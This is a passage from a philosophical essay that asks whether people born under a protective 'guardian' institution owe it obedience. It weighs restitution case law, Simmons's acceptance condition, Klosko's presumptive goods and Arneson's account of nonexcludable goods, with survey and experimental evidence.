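But the homeowners could have asked her before they started. She might have said that she was about to sell the house or had a cheaper plan. They made the decision for her by building first and sending the bill later, and the size of the benefit doesn't obviously excuse that. Intuitions about such a case conflict, so it helps to look at how judges have decided real ones.

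### Why courts usually refuse payment

The law of restitution for unjust enrichment deals with these cases. The Harvard Law Review's *Unjust Enrichment* explains that it makes a person liable because of what she has gained at another's expense, whether or not she is to blame. In practice, courts usually reject claims for benefits that the recipient did not request, although the principle seems to support the view that descendants owe a debt, since their gain is large and they need not have done anything wrong.

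The classic English case is *Falcke v Scottish Imperial Insurance Co* (1886). A man whose claim on a life insurance policy ranked behind others paid a premium that kept the policy from lapsing, then claimed a charge on it for the money. The Court of Appeal refused. Falcke, who stood to benefit, had not requested the payment, known about it or gone along with it. Lord Justice Bowen said that "liabilities are not to be forced upon people behind their backs" and held that spending money or labour to preserve another person's property does not by itself oblige the owner to repay it.

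Two years later, in *Ulmer v. Farnsworth* (1888), the Supreme Judicial Court of Maine ruled against the owners of a lime quarry who had sued the owner of a higher quarry to make him pay for drainage. Water ran down from his quarry, through one that lay between them, and into theirs, where they pumped it out. The court reasoned that they had installed the pump mainly to drain their own quarry, that the water reached them because they had dug deeper than he had, and that any benefit to him was incidental. His silence did not count against him either, because he had no right to interfere with their pump and so had no duty to announce that he wouldn't pay for it.

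The owners also claimed a local custom of paying one cent for each cask of lime burned from rock from a quarry that someone else had drained. The judges found the custom too recent and too irregular to have the force of law. More importantly, they held that even a well-proved custom could only help interpret a contract, not create one. If they were right, a descendant could not owe obedience simply because the people around her had always treated it as owed in return for safety.

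The modern American rule is similar. Courts use the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Restitution and Unjust Enrichment* (2011) as a guide to the subject. A Florida District Court of Appeal (2024) quotes its rule that there is "no liability in restitution for an unrequested benefit voluntarily conferred", except in specific circumstances that justify the intervention. Laycock (2012), in *Restoring Restitution to the Canon*, describes this as a strong presumption against forced exchanges, which make people pay for benefits they might not have wanted.

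This is partly because a benefit's market price doesn't show what it is worth to the person who gets it. A new roof may add thousands to the value of a house whose owner would rather have spent the money on her children. Negotiating beforehand lets her decide for herself. If providers could collect payment afterwards, they would have less reason to negotiate.

If unrequested benefits created debts, there would also be no end to them. Friedmann (2003), in *Unjust Enrichment, Pursuance of Self-Interest, and the Limits of Free Riding*, observes that many benefits of living in society are free, including some that come from identifiable people. The first writer of detective stories has no claim against later writers in the genre, and a theatre owner cannot charge the nearby ice-cream shop for the customers who come to see the show. Friedmann points out that a property owner owes nothing when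 the market raises the property's value, just as he has no claim against anyone when the value falls. He also discusses a rule against charging for benefits that someone confers while pursuing his own interests. That rule would cover the quarry owners and Nozick's book-throwing enthusiast, and probably also any founders who built the guardian mainly to save themselves.

A court's refusal to order payment doesn't prove that the recipient has no moral debt. Judges may refuse because the benefit is hard to value or because they fear too many lawsuits, and neither reason matters to someone deciding privately what she ought to do. But the worry about making other people's choices for them is a moral one, similar to Nozick's.

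### The unconscious patient

Courts do make exceptions, and the one most like rescue from catastrophe is emergency medical care. In *Cotnam v. Wisdom* (1907), an Arkansas case, a streetcar accident threw A. M. Harrison to the pavement and left him unconscious. Someone at the scene sent for Dr Wisdom, who called in Dr Abel, a more experienced surgeon. They operated on Harrison's fractured skull, but he died soon afterwards without waking up. The doctors claimed $2,000 from his estate.

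The administrator of the estate objected that Harrison had never agreed to anything. The court accepted this but still held that his estate had to pay, because the law may treat a helpless person as if he had promised to pay for necessary services that others gave him in good faith. The judges acknowledged that this promise was a fiction. They quoted an earlier decision which said that courts had invented it because they had no other suitable way to make people meet a plain obligation.

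The fiction makes sense because the usual reasons for refusing payment do not apply. The doctors could not negotiate with Harrison, and waiting until they could might have killed him. They also ran little risk of forcing on him something he would have declined, since nearly everyone in his condition would want a surgeon. French law has long recognised a comparable situation, which Friedmann describes as managing another person's affairs without a mandate.

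The court held that the doctors could recover only reasonable pay for their time, service and skill, whether or not the operation did any good. Harrison's wealth could not increase the amount, because the services were the same whether the patient was a prince or a pauper. The jury had awarded $650 after hearing that his estate was worth about $18,500 and would go to nieces and nephews. The court reversed the judgment because that evidence might have increased the award. Two of the judges disagreed about excluding evidence of his wealth, though they agreed that the doctors should be paid.

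A more recent exception, outside emergencies, comes from a California case summarised by the law firm Severson. A consultant had contracted with a landowner to get the taxes on his land reduced, for 30 per cent of the saving. By the time the consultant succeeded, another company had bought the land at a foreclosure sale, so the buyer received the tax reduction of about $140,000. The court let the consultant's claim proceed, reasoning that restitution would not force an exchange on the buyer, who would only be handing over part of the money it had saved.

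### Are descendants like the patient?

Protecting young descendants looks much like operating on Harrison. Nobody can ask unborn people or small children whether they want protection from a global catastrophe, and waiting for their answer could kill them. We can safely assume that nearly all of them would want it. *Cotnam v. Wisdom* also removes one excuse. In the test case, 80 of 100 descendants would have survived without the guardian, and any one of them might say that it never did anything for her. But Harrison's estate had to pay even though the surgeons failed to save him, so the fee does not depend on the outcome for the individual.

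The resemblance weakens when the descendants grow up, because adults can say whether they want a guardian. Harrison never regained consciousness. If he had, and had told the doctors to leave, they could not have kept treating and billing him on the ground that he had once been unable to answer. A guardian, however, can't stop protecting one person while it protects everyone else. This may excuse it for continuing to protect someone who objects, but the emergency rule doesn't cover her, because that rule is for people who cannot be asked.

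Even if the comparison holds throughout a descendant's life, it supports only a bill for reasonable costs. The surgeons could not charge Harrison what his life was worth to him, so the guardian's supporters could not use his case to charge a descendant for the full value of 19 points of safety. If the guardian is self-sufficient, the descendant would mainly owe her share of the cost of running it. The rule about princes and paupers would also make the guardian's charge harder to justify as a debt for rescue, since 4 per cent of a rich woman's income is far more than 4 per cent of a poor man's and both get the same protection. There may be good reasons to charge the rich more, but they would be reasons for a fair tax rather than for a debt.

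The California case might support a further payment. If the guardian made armies unnecessary and everyone's taxes fell, descendants would save money they would otherwise have spent on defence. Asking for some of that money would not force them to buy anything. But the claim could not exceed what they had saved, and the consultant had at least worked under a contract that set his fee.

None of these decisions gives the rescuer anything close to a right to obedience. If Harrison had lived, he would have owed the surgeons a fee and nothing more. They could not have ordered him to stop riding streetcars, even for his own safety. A duty to obey the guardian would never end and would cover rules that nobody had yet made. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Simmons's remark, in a discussion of gratitude, that benefactors have no special right to decide what counts as a fitting return.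 Founders who gave their descendants safety and demanded obedience in return would be claiming that right.

A defender can object that money cannot repay the benefit people receive under a shared-restraint guardian. A descendant who runs a dangerous experiment and sends her neighbours a cheque has not given them the restraint they gave her. This is a good reason to look beyond the law of restitution, which turns a benefit into a sum that someone can pay off. But a duty to return restraint for restraint has to come from fair play, which requires the descendant to be a participant in the scheme. Receiving a benefit is not enough to make her one, just as an unconscious patient does not participate in the operation that helps him.

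## When does someone born into a scheme accept its benefits?

On Rawls's version, fair play binds only people who have accepted a scheme's benefits. Simmons uses a story about a mad doctor to show how accepting a benefit differs from receiving one. The doctor kidnaps a man and injects him with an experimental drug that makes him much stronger and more intelligent. The man has clearly benefited, but it would be absurd to say that he accepted the benefit.

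He might be delighted with his new strength the next morning, but he didn't accept the injection, because by then it was over. A guardian's protection, however, continues throughout a descendant's life. She can't have accepted the safety she received as a baby, but she could start accepting it at twenty, when she understands what it is and where it comes from. If acceptance creates the duty, she owes nothing for her childhood.

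Under Simmons's test, a person accepts a benefit only if they either tried to get it and succeeded, or took it willingly and knowingly. Someone who resisted the benefit, or got it without knowing, has merely received it. Song (2012), in *Acceptance, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, uses this test to defend a duty to obey the law. He thinks the first condition is superfluous, because people who try to get something and succeed have taken it willingly and knowingly. The second condition matters more for descendants, since they get the guardian's protection without trying.

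### Open and readily available benefits

Simmons calls a benefit open if people cannot avoid it without considerable inconvenience. The residents of Nozick's neighbourhood could escape the loudspeakers only by staying indoors with the windows shut. Simmons thinks most benefits of government are open, including the rule of law, military defence and pollution control, which people can avoid only by emigrating.

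A readily available benefit is one that people get only by taking steps to get it. If the neighbours had rented a building and put on shows there, anyone who didn't like the shows could have stayed away. The police provide benefits of both kinds. Their patrols make everyone in the area safer, and a householder can also ask them to watch her house while she is on holiday.

It is usually obvious whether someone has accepted a readily available benefit, because she had to go and get it. Accepting an open benefit depends on what a person thinks, so two people can behave the same way although only one of them has accepted it. According to Simmons, someone who accepts an open benefit does not regard it as forced on her. She thinks it is worth the burdens that come with it, so she would take both if she had the choice. She also understands that the benefit comes from a cooperative scheme.

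Song finds support for the acceptance condition in how people argue about obligations. They rarely argue about whether someone who goes out of her way for a benefit owes a share of the burden, but they often argue about benefits that nobody can avoid. If only receiving a benefit mattered, people should argue about both kinds of case equally. This is some evidence for his view, but not much, because someone who seeks out a benefit also shows that she values it. A theory based on how much people gain could therefore explain the same pattern.

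People can avoid Simmons's open benefits if they go to enough trouble, but nobody could avoid the protection of a planet-wide guardian. Simmons says that we clearly have not accepted benefits that reach us in ways we have no control over. Read strictly, this would mean that no descendant could ever accept the guardian's protection. But he also thinks it is possible to accept an unavoidable benefit, and that seems right. A woman who loves her street's clean pavements, knows that her neighbours sweep them and would gladly take a turn seems to have accepted the clean street, even though it would have been clean whatever she thought.

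If descendants can accept their safety, most would easily meet the condition about price, given the test case's numbers. Simmons doubts that citizens of real states generally meet it, because many face high taxes, military service or laws restricting private pleasures and think they are getting a bad deal. The condition about cooperation is harder to meet. Nobody could meet it under a self-sufficient guardian, and even under shared restraint many descendants might regard their 4 per cent as the price of a service.

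A guardian could also offer readily available benefits. For example, it might inspect a laboratory whenever the owner asked, using capacity that exists only because other people refrain from risky work. An owner who asked for an inspection would have accepted that service and might owe a fair share of the burden it places on others. That would not mean she had accepted everything else the guardian does, just as a householder who asks the police to watch her house has not accepted the country's nuclear weapons.

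### Jones at the well

Simmons uses the example of Jones to show that people can accept a benefit without consenting to the scheme that provides it. The water in Jones's neighbourhood is yellowish and tastes bad, so the majority votes at a meeting to dig a public well. Jones angrily announces that he wants nothing to do with it and that nothing could make him agree to such a ridiculous project. The others dig, pay for and maintain the well. Jones grows envious of their clean water and starts going to the well every night to take some home, knowing nobody will miss it.

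Jones is clearly a free rider, and Simmons thinks he has an obligation to do his part. Since Jones plainly refused, this obligation cannot come from consent. Simmons thinks it comes from his acceptance of the water. Jones can have the obligation without realising it, because acceptance, unlike consent, does not require a person to understand that she is taking on an obligation. She needs to understand only what she is getting and where it comes from.

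Jones's case might not support the principle of fair play, because the neighbours own the well and taking their water without permission is wrong whether or not the principle is sound. But suppose they had left the well open to anyone who passed, with a sign asking regular users to help with the upkeep. Jones would not be stealing, but it would still be shabby of him to fill his buckets every night and never help.

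Simmons thinks the principle also covers people less awkward than Jones. In his view, most members of cooperative schemes never face a clear choice about joining. They go along, taking the benefits and carrying the burdens. This is not consent either, but accepting the benefits can still bind them.

A descendant can't behave like Jones, because she receives the guardian's protection without doing anything to get it. Jones's trips to the well show that he wanted the water after all. If it had run into his kitchen whether he wanted it or not, his speech at the meeting would have been good evidence that he had not accepted it. A descendant who denounces the guardian and goes on living safely has done nothing comparable to making those trips.

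### Willie and Sam

Simmons's version of the principle excuses some people many of us would blame. He imagines a neighbourhood beautification scheme that requires tenants to spend some time at weekends working on community property. Two tenants, Oscar and Willie, refuse. Oscar prefers crabgrass and long weeds, so the neighbours don't feel that he is taking advantage of them, although they try to drive him out. Willie likes a neat neighbourhood as much as anyone, but he likes his spare time more and says he would rather live somewhere ugly than do the work.

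The neighbourhood council would probably accuse Willie of free riding, since he receives the same benefits as everyone else and contributes nothing. Simmons thinks this accusation would be wrong. Willie believes the benefit isn't worth the burden and would prefer to have neither, so he has not accepted the benefit.

To support this, Simmons compares Willie with Sam, a travelling salesman who works only in that neighbourhood. Sam spends forty hours a week there and enjoys how it looks. Willie works elsewhere, so he may get his forty hours of enjoyment at weekends. Neither has done anything to join the scheme. Willie is a member only because the council voted to include tenants, and Simmons imagines the council making Sam an honorary member too, because the residents adore him. If it then told Sam to weed the flower beds, everyone would laugh. Simmons sees no important difference between the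 two men, and concludes that it is a mistake to feel that Willie owes something.

The comparison is clever but not decisive. We may be assuming that Sam does his share of the weeding wherever he lives. If he lived in a van and enjoyed other people's gardens all his life without helping anyone, asking him for an afternoon's work would seem less ridiculous. This matters for the guardian, because everyone on the planet lives under it permanently. The nearest equivalent to Sam would be an islander who has never had contact with the outside world. Sending her a bill for her safety would be laughable, but that could be because she has never heard of the guardian, and most descendants would not have this excuse.

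Willie's equivalent is the biologist who would rather face a 20 in 100 chance of dying in a catastrophe than give up her forbidden subject. She may value safety as much as her neighbours do and enjoy as much of it. On Simmons's view she owes them nothing for it, because she does not think it is worth giving up her subject. A baker could also claim that safety is not worth paying 4 per cent of her income, but her claim would be harder to believe.

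### Being "dropped into" a scheme

Simmons applies this to people born into a state. In Nozick's example, the neighbours build their scheme around the listener, while citizens are "dropped into" one that is already running, but Simmons sees no significant difference between the two situations. The benefits citizens receive are mostly open, and he thinks most citizens lack the beliefs needed to accept them. He concludes that fair play accounts for the political obligations of at most "a very few citizens in a very few actual states", and more likely of none.

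The listener had a quiet street until her neighbours put up loudspeakers without her agreement. The guardian already existed when the descendant was born, so setting it up did not disrupt her life, and nobody could have asked for her agreement. She therefore has less reason to complain that people imposed on her, but this does not mean that she has accepted anything, just as the unconscious patient had no complaint against his surgeons but had not accepted their treatment.

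If Simmons is right, the duty to obey will not be general. *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits* points out that if benefits bind only those who accept them, and many people do not want or accept them, then many people have no obligation. Two descendants could live next door to each other, equally safe and subject to the same rules, and only one would owe obedience. Those who want a duty for everybody must therefore loosen the acceptance condition, show that nearly everyone meets it, or drop it for goods as important as survival.

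### Taking part without thinking about it

Dagger (1997) and the legal scholar Samantha Besson (2005) take the first course. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they reply that Simmons draws too sharp a line between receiving benefits and accepting them. In their view, some people receive benefits passively and others accept them knowingly and willingly, but a great many actively take part in a practice without being fully aware, in everyday life, that they are taking on an obligation to do their part.

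This disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Simmons requires people to know only that their benefits come from cooperation, not that they are taking on an obligation. A descendant who pays her 4 per cent, keeps away from forbidden research and reports a suspicious laboratory may know where her benefits come from but rarely think about it, much as a commuter knows that somebody drives the train. Song similarly says that citizens who barely notice what they get from the state must at least recognise that someone has to provide their safety.

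It is less clear that taking part shows willingness. A descendant who complies because the guardian would otherwise stop her takes part as a conscript does in a war, and it would be odd if his two years of service obliged him to serve a third. Simmons similarly says that people who go along with a scheme lead others to expect that they will continue, but that this does not show they have undertaken to do so.

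So participation probably binds a descendant only if it includes things she could have chosen not to do. The woman who scolds her neighbours for evading the rules meets this standard, because demanding that others keep the rules is good evidence that she thinks the scheme is worth its burdens.

### Refusing in bad faith

Because accepting an open benefit depends on attitude, a person could apparently escape the duty by changing her attitude. A descendant who appreciates her neighbours' restraint would owe them the same in return, but she would owe them nothing if she talked herself into resenting the guardian. Renzo (2013), in *Fairness, self-deception and political obligation*, takes this problem seriously. He thinks some people believe they don't need the state's protection only because the belief lets them enjoy that protection without contributing.

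Renzo's solution is to ask whether such a person would still reject the benefit in the nearest possible world where a wish to free-ride had not biased her beliefs, provided that world is close enough to the actual one. If she would, she owes no share of the costs, however important the benefit is.

Renzo illustrates this with Anna, whose country is suffering from a deadly virus. The government adds an antidote to the water of everyone who pays a special tax. Anna refuses to take part, although she has good reason to believe that she will die early without the antidote. The government secretly treats her water anyway. Renzo thinks she may owe gratitude for her life, but has no duty of fairness to pay the tax. If the biologist means what she says, her position is like Anna's, unlike that of a baker who first raises a principled objection to the guardian on the day her tax bill arrives.

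Some philosophers would go further and ignore unreasonable attitudes. Song discusses Richard Arneson's example of a racist who thinks, for no good reason, that it is unfair for black and white people to get the same return on their contributions, and who therefore believes that the scheme is not worth its burdens to him. Gregory Kavka proposed an objective standard, under which a participant owes his share if his benefits exceed his burdens, whether or not he agrees that they do. Song rejects this standard by comparison with contracts. If someone turns down an excellent contract for a stupid reason, we may criticise him, but the contract does not bind him.

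Kavka's standard would bind nearly every descendant in the test case who takes part in the scheme. But what a descendant wanted would then no longer matter, and Nozick's objection about the thrown book would apply again.

Renzo also separates what a person owes from how others may treat her. Because other people can't see whether she is deceiving herself, he thinks that someone who rejects a vital benefit must offer plausible reasons, and that if she can't, others may treat her as if she had the duty, even though she might not. That could help a court decide what to do with the baker. It is less help to a descendant asking what she owes, because a court's permission to treat her as if she had the duty would not give her that duty.

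### Attitudes learned under a guardian

Descendants may accept the guardian because they grew up under it. Simmons observes in *Political Obligation and Authority* that people often obey and support governments out of fear of punishment, habit, and non-rational attachment to a community or state. A guardian that lasted several generations could produce all three without deliberate indoctrination.

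Song doesn't think unreflective acceptance is a problem. He says that people sometimes consent mindlessly or out of habit, and that their consent still counts if they were free and had adequate information, so the same should be true of acceptance. This is reasonable for ordinary habits, since someone who has bought the same newspaper for thirty years without thinking about it still has to pay for it.

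But someone brought up under a guardian might lack both freedom and adequate information. Suppose the biologist values the loss of her subject at 25 per cent of her lifetime income. With the 4 per cent she pays, the guardian costs her 29 per cent and gives her safety worth 19 per cent, so she would turn it down if she could. But her school falsely taught her that people without a guardian face a 60 in 100 chance of dying in a catastrophe. She thinks she is getting 59 points of safety, so she supports the guardian warmly. It is hard to see how acceptance based on a false figure could bind her, particularly if the guardian wrote the textbook.

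The same lie makes less difference to a baker who loses nothing through the research ban. She believes she gains 55 per cent when she actually gains 15, but she would still accept the guardian if she knew the true figures. Renzo designed his question for people who deceive themselves into refusing, but a similar question could help with people whom others have deceived into accepting. We can ask whether a descendant would still accept her safety if she knew the facts.

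That approach works for a single false belief, but not for a whole upbringing. Someone who had grown up without any guardian would have had different fears, a different education and probably a different career, so we can learn little from her opinion about what this descendant really wants. Renzo relies only on situations close to the actual one. We also cannot discredit an attitude just by showing that the descendant learned it as a child, because she learned her objections to murder in the same way.

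A better test is whether a descendant could have come to think otherwise. If descendants can read the founders' critics, see the real risk estimates and argue publicly for abolishing the guardian, those who still think its protection justifies what they give up have accepted it about as freely as people accept anything they grew up with. If the guardian suppresses such arguments, their approval is very weak evidence of acceptance. The founders would therefore have a practical reason to let people criticise the guardian, since otherwise nobody could tell whether its subjects had accepted its protection or merely received it.

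### What people say about their obligations

Simmons based his claims about citizens' attitudes on his own impressions, and Song thinks surveys prove him wrong. In US General Social Survey data from 1972 to 2006, 95.7 per cent of respondents called voting very or somewhat important, and 95.1 per cent said the same of jury service. On a seven-point scale of importance, 91.4 per cent rated paying taxes at five or higher. In a pilot study for a national election survey, more than 95 per cent agreed that the American form of government was still the best for them, and 90 per cent disagreed that there was not much about it to be proud of.

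Song admits that none of these questions is about acceptance. People could think their government is the best available only because they expect the others to be worse. He replies that this is psychologically unlikely when they also express pride and consider their civic duties important. He imagines Nozick's neighbourhood with 95 per cent of residents proud of the loudspeakers and convinced that doing their shifts is important, and finds it hard to believe that they do not accept the broadcasts.

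This makes it plausible that most Americans take the state's benefits willingly, but the questions are weak evidence of whether they take them knowingly in Simmons's sense. Someone can be proud of her country and strict about paying her taxes while thinking of public order as something the government sells her. Descendants' answers would be even harder to interpret, because people who had never lived without the guardian would have little to compare it with.

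People may also say one thing and do another. Song cites a review by the social psychologist Tom Tyler of sixteen studies on support for authorities and compliance with the law. In the studies that reported correlations, the average was 0.42, so support accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. That is a fairly strong relationship for social science, but much of the remaining variation could be due to other causes, such as fear and habit.

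Even if Song is right about acceptance, his account doesn't require obedience to every rule. He thinks a driver who goes one mile per hour over the limit has probably not violated any moral obligation, because fairness requires people to follow only the rules that participants actually expect one another to keep. He compares this with baseball, where umpires enforce a strike zone quite different from the official one. If descendants generally tolerated harmless experiments that the guardian's rules forbade, accepting its protection might not oblige the chemist to give up hers.

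Klosko asked ordinary people about their obligations more directly, in ten small focus groups described in his book *Political Obligations* (2005). The participants strongly believed that they had political obligations, and they based them on the benefits the state provides. They also tied their own duty to obey closely to the requirement that everyone else obey too, which is nearer to fair play than Simmons would have predicted. But they made exceptions for laws they thought served no real social purpose. On that view, descendants would have little duty to follow the leftover rules of a self-sufficient guardian.

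Klosko thinks widely shared beliefs like these count against philosophers who deny that there are political obligations, because a moral theory ought to fit our considered moral beliefs. Leslie Green objects that this confuses different ways of building a theory, and Song, who reports the objection, sympathises with it. Song instead uses surveys to argue that people's attitudes show they have accepted benefits, and he derives their duty from the principle of fair play rather than from their belief that they have one. If that principle is wrong, the surveys can't show that people have a duty.

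These attitudes can also change quickly. *Did George Floyd's Murder Shape the Public's Felt Obligation to Obey* reports a US study that surveyed people three times at three-week intervals, twice before the police killing of George Floyd in 2020 and once after it. Participants' normative sense of obligation, roughly the feeling that they ought to obey, was stable before the killing and fell by an estimated 0.19 points afterwards (95 per cent interval 0.14 to 0.24). Liberal-leaning participants accounted for most of the effects. Participants' sense of coercive obligation, roughly the feeling that they had no choice, rose throughout. People who feel less obliged may still accept benefits. But if duties depend on attitudes, a scandal involving the guardian could free some descendants from theirs within weeks, even though they were as safe as before.

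### Chosen and imposed rules

The founders chose the guardian's rules and the descendants inherited them, so it would help to know whether people treat rules differently when they have chosen them. Farmers are less likely to break irrigation rules they made themselves, and Swiss cantons with more democratic participation have less tax evasion. But these communities may differ in other ways, such as having more cooperative people, who would both vote for good rules and keep them.

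In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) designed an experiment to separate these explanations. Participants in groups of four played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a partner randomly chosen from the group each round. Each player earned 50 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator earned 10. Fifty points were worth a dollar.

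The groups then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperating partner, which would cut the defector's earnings from 60 points to 48. The majority decided in some groups, while in others a computer ignored the votes and decided at random. The researchers told participants which had happened and let them play another ten rounds. They then compared people who had voted the same way and faced the same payoffs to see whether it mattered that a group had chosen its own rule.

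The fine raised cooperation in both cases, but the increase was 40 per cent larger when the group had voted to introduce the fine. Dal Bó and colleagues concluded that information participants gained from the result of the vote did not explain the difference. *Democracy and resilient pro-social behavioral change*, a later experimental paper, calls this kind of effect a "democracy premium" and cites an experiment by Tyran and Feld (2006) that also found one.

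Participants may have cooperated more under a fine they had chosen because they felt a duty to one another, or because choosing it together made them confident that their partners would cooperate. With the fine in place, a player whose partner cooperates earns 50 points by cooperating and 48 by defecting. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff for anyone who is more than about 94 per cent sure that her partner will cooperate. In the shared-restraint version, a descendant who is certain that everyone else will comply still saves 4 per cent by breaking the rules, so her compliance would be better evidence of a sense of fairness.

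Even if the participants felt a duty, the experiment could not show that they had one, or that the groups whose votes the computer ignored had less of one. A participant who voted for the fine had also agreed to it, so any duty she had might have come from her vote rather than the benefit. A vote reflects acceptance only if the voters understand what they are voting on. Dal Bó's review of this research presents another experiment suggesting that people's support for efficient rules may depend on how well they understand the situation.

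Imposed rules sometimes work better than chosen ones. In *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, Eriksson and Strimling (2012) sorted participants into cooperative and non-cooperative types by how they behaved in a game about contributing to a common fund. They then had groups of a single type play the game repeatedly under a system of rules, monitoring, rewards and punishments. When punishments were high and the group could not change the rules, both types generally followed rules that demanded large contributions. When groups could vote on how the system developed, the non-cooperative groups did not reach high levels of cooperation.

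Founders who expected uncooperative descendants might take this as a reason to make the guardian's rules unchangeable in order to keep people safe. But the non-cooperative groups may have paid because punishments were high, and someone who pays because refusing would cost more has not shown that she accepts the scheme, let alone that she owes it anything.

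## Does indispensable protection bind people who never accepted it?

George Klosko thinks defenders of fair play should stop looking for signs that people have accepted their benefits, because receiving a sufficiently important good is enough to oblige them. If he is right, the duty to comply could cover almost everyone, including descendants who have never thought about the guardian.

In *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, Klosko replaces Nozick's loudspeakers and clean streets with more serious cases. In one, a small territory is surrounded by hostile neighbours whose rulers announce that they will massacre everyone in it. The inhabitants respond with compulsory military service for men and women, yearly reserve duty and plans for rapid mobilisation. One man would rather get on with his business than serve, and enough others serve to keep him safe. Klosko thinks the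 man is obviously a free rider, although he never asked for the scheme. He says the same about a driver who ignores restrictions that keep polluted air breathable, and about someone who won't save water in a drought that threatens the crops everybody lives on.

### Klosko's three conditions

Klosko argues that a good nobody can be excluded from creates a duty to contribute if three conditions hold. The good must be worth the effort people put into providing it. It must be a presumptive good, meaning one so necessary to an acceptable life that we may presume everyone wants it, whatever else they want. And the scheme that provides it must distribute its benefits and burdens fairly. He models presumptive goods on Rawls's primary goods, and his examples include physical security and protection from a hostile environment.

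The fair-play argument applies easily to national defence and public order. Hardly anyone can carry out any plan while soldiers or gangs threaten their life, so we can presume that people want both, and both are normally worth large sacrifices. We can also show more easily than with most goods that the benefits are shared fairly, since one citizen's safety from invasion leaves no less for anyone else.

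The first condition excludes hopeless causes. The people of the small city of Melos could expect to die if they resisted the overwhelming Athenian force that confronted them. Freedom mattered enormously to them, but Klosko doesn't think a citizen had an obligation to join a defence that was very likely to fail. He says the same about the defenders of the Alamo in 1836, whose commander let anyone leave who wanted to. A descendant would be in a similar position if most people had already stopped keeping the rules of a shared-restraint guardian. She would not owe her restraint, because it could no longer make anyone safer.

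### Why acceptance drops out

If three neighbours dig a well, they can keep a fourth away from it, so Klosko thinks she should decide whether to take the water and share the work. Nobody can exclude a single citizen from national defence, and in such cases, he argues, the importance of the good "overrides the outsider's usual right to choose whether he wishes to cooperate". He bases a citizen's duty on what she actually receives through other people's efforts, not on hypothetical consent, even though nearly everyone would choose to be defended in return for the usual share of the burdens.

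Receiving an important benefit is not always enough to create an obligation, though, as one of Klosko's own later examples shows. In *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits*, Beth will die without a kidney transplant. The members of a cooperative scheme donate organs to one another when needed, and one of them offers her a kidney. She refuses, but the scheme's doctors sedate her and transplant it anyway. Klosko thinks she has no obligation of fairness to the scheme, even though it saved her life. He then changes the story so that Beth wants the kidney and refuses only to avoid the obligation, knowing that the doctors will operate whatever she says. In this case, he thinks she does have an obligation of fairness.

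The difference between the two cases is whether Beth means her refusal. People who refuse a kidney or a share in a well normally go without it, so we can usually take them at their word. A citizen who refuses national defence is still defended, and she saves money if her refusal cancels her duty. Klosko therefore requires her to be sincere and to have reasonable arguments. As a first check he proposes an "alternative test", in which she explains how she would cope if refusing the good meant losing it. A man who says he can replace the army with his own pistol fails this test, but a devout pacifist who is ready to live undefended may well pass.

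This is more plausible than saying that importance overrides choice. A descendant's need for protection is now evidence that she would not refuse it if she had to live with the result, and no longer cancels her right to refuse. Klosko already allowed, in a footnote to his earlier article, that someone with unusual beliefs might be free of the duty, so he has perhaps changed his emphasis more than his theory.

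### Arneson on goods nobody can refuse

Richard Arneson also rejects the acceptance condition, but he relies less on the good's importance. He defended duties to help provide public goods in a 1982 article. *Political Obligations and Public Goods* (Taylor 2021) identifies that article as a source for limiting the principle of fairness to nonexcludable goods, which a group can't provide to some members while withholding them from others.

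Arneson (2011), in *Doubting and Defending the Principle of Fairness*, gives the example of farmers in a valley threatened by bandits. They take turns as sentries, and all take up arms when a sentry raises the alarm. If nearly everyone joins in, each farmer is much less likely to be killed or robbed. The sentries cannot guard the valley without protecting every farm in it.

Arneson agrees with Nozick that throwing a book into someone's house doesn't create a debt. The thrower could have negotiated first, and by not doing so he gave up any complaint about not being paid. The sentries usually can't negotiate, because they cannot bargain separately with everyone they protect or withdraw the protection from a farmer who won't pay. This answers Nozick's most general objection well, because it explains why the thrower may not charge without implying the same about the sentries. The founders of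 a guardian were even less able to bargain with people not yet born.

The valley's defence cannot protect anyone without protecting everyone, so Arneson thinks it makes no sense to require willing acceptance. A farmer who wrongly believes that the sentries do him no good is still a free rider, just as someone who takes your car without permission acts wrongly whether or not he means to mistreat you. The farmer may not deserve blame if his mistake is honest, but Arneson thinks we should separate blame from the question of whether he acted wrongly.

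The political philosopher David Estlund doubts that people can take advantage of others without taking anything. Arneson replies with a robbery in which the cash register springs open and throws money into a bystander's lap. The bystander did nothing to get the money, but it would be wrong for him to keep it. The case shows that a passive person can act wrongly, but it only loosely resembles inherited protection, because the money belongs to somebody and the bystander can give it back. A descendant has nothing of her neighbours' to return, so we still need a reason why their restraint means she should restrain herself too.

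Garrett Cullity, in *Moral Free Riding* (1995), likewise argues that free riding can be unfair even if the free rider never voluntarily accepted the good. He disagrees with Arneson about whether the good has to be nonexcludable. His example, as Arneson reports it, is a train on which passengers are trusted to put a dollar in a box. The railway could keep people off the train, but it still seems unfair to ride without paying. Arneson answers that the passengers' honesty also keeps the fare low by saving the cost of inspectors, and nobody on the train can be denied the low fare. The guardian's protection is nonexcludable, so on both views a descendant could owe something for it without having accepted it.

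Christopher Wellman objects that it is paternalistic to coerce people on the ground that they benefit. Arneson points out that a paternalist restricts someone for her own good, whereas the farmers force a free rider to contribute for the sake of those who already do. That distinction seems right, and it applies to the shared-restraint guardian too. But if the guardian stopped a descendant from smoking for her own good, it could not use this defence.

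Arneson also accepts a limit that would help the chemist. He says that in some schemes, such as an inefficient water-rationing scheme, following the rules burdens a person without helping anyone, and then it isn't unfair to enjoy the benefits without complying. Simmons reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the lawn-watering ban. If Arneson is right, fairness does not require the chemist to give up a safe experiment unless her restraint helps someone.

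### Is protection from catastrophe indispensable?

In *The Moral Obligation to Obey the Law*, Klosko counts defence, law and order, and protection from deadly diseases and natural disasters as presumptive goods. Protection from global catastrophe seems to be one too. The typical descendant under the shared-restraint guardian also gains far more than she gives up, so if the burdens are fair, she is bound under Klosko's theory as soon as she is old enough to have duties.

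But she does not need this protection in quite the way she needs food, because 80 descendants in 100 would escape catastrophe without the guardian. The founders presumably lived with a similar risk before they built it, and many of them would have called their lives acceptable. The protection could still be a presumptive good, as national defence is, even though not every undefended country would be invaded. But whether it is one depends on how much risk the guardian removes. If the risk without it were only 2 in 100, most people would still like to be rid of the extra percentage point, but it would be hard to claim that nobody could live acceptably with it.

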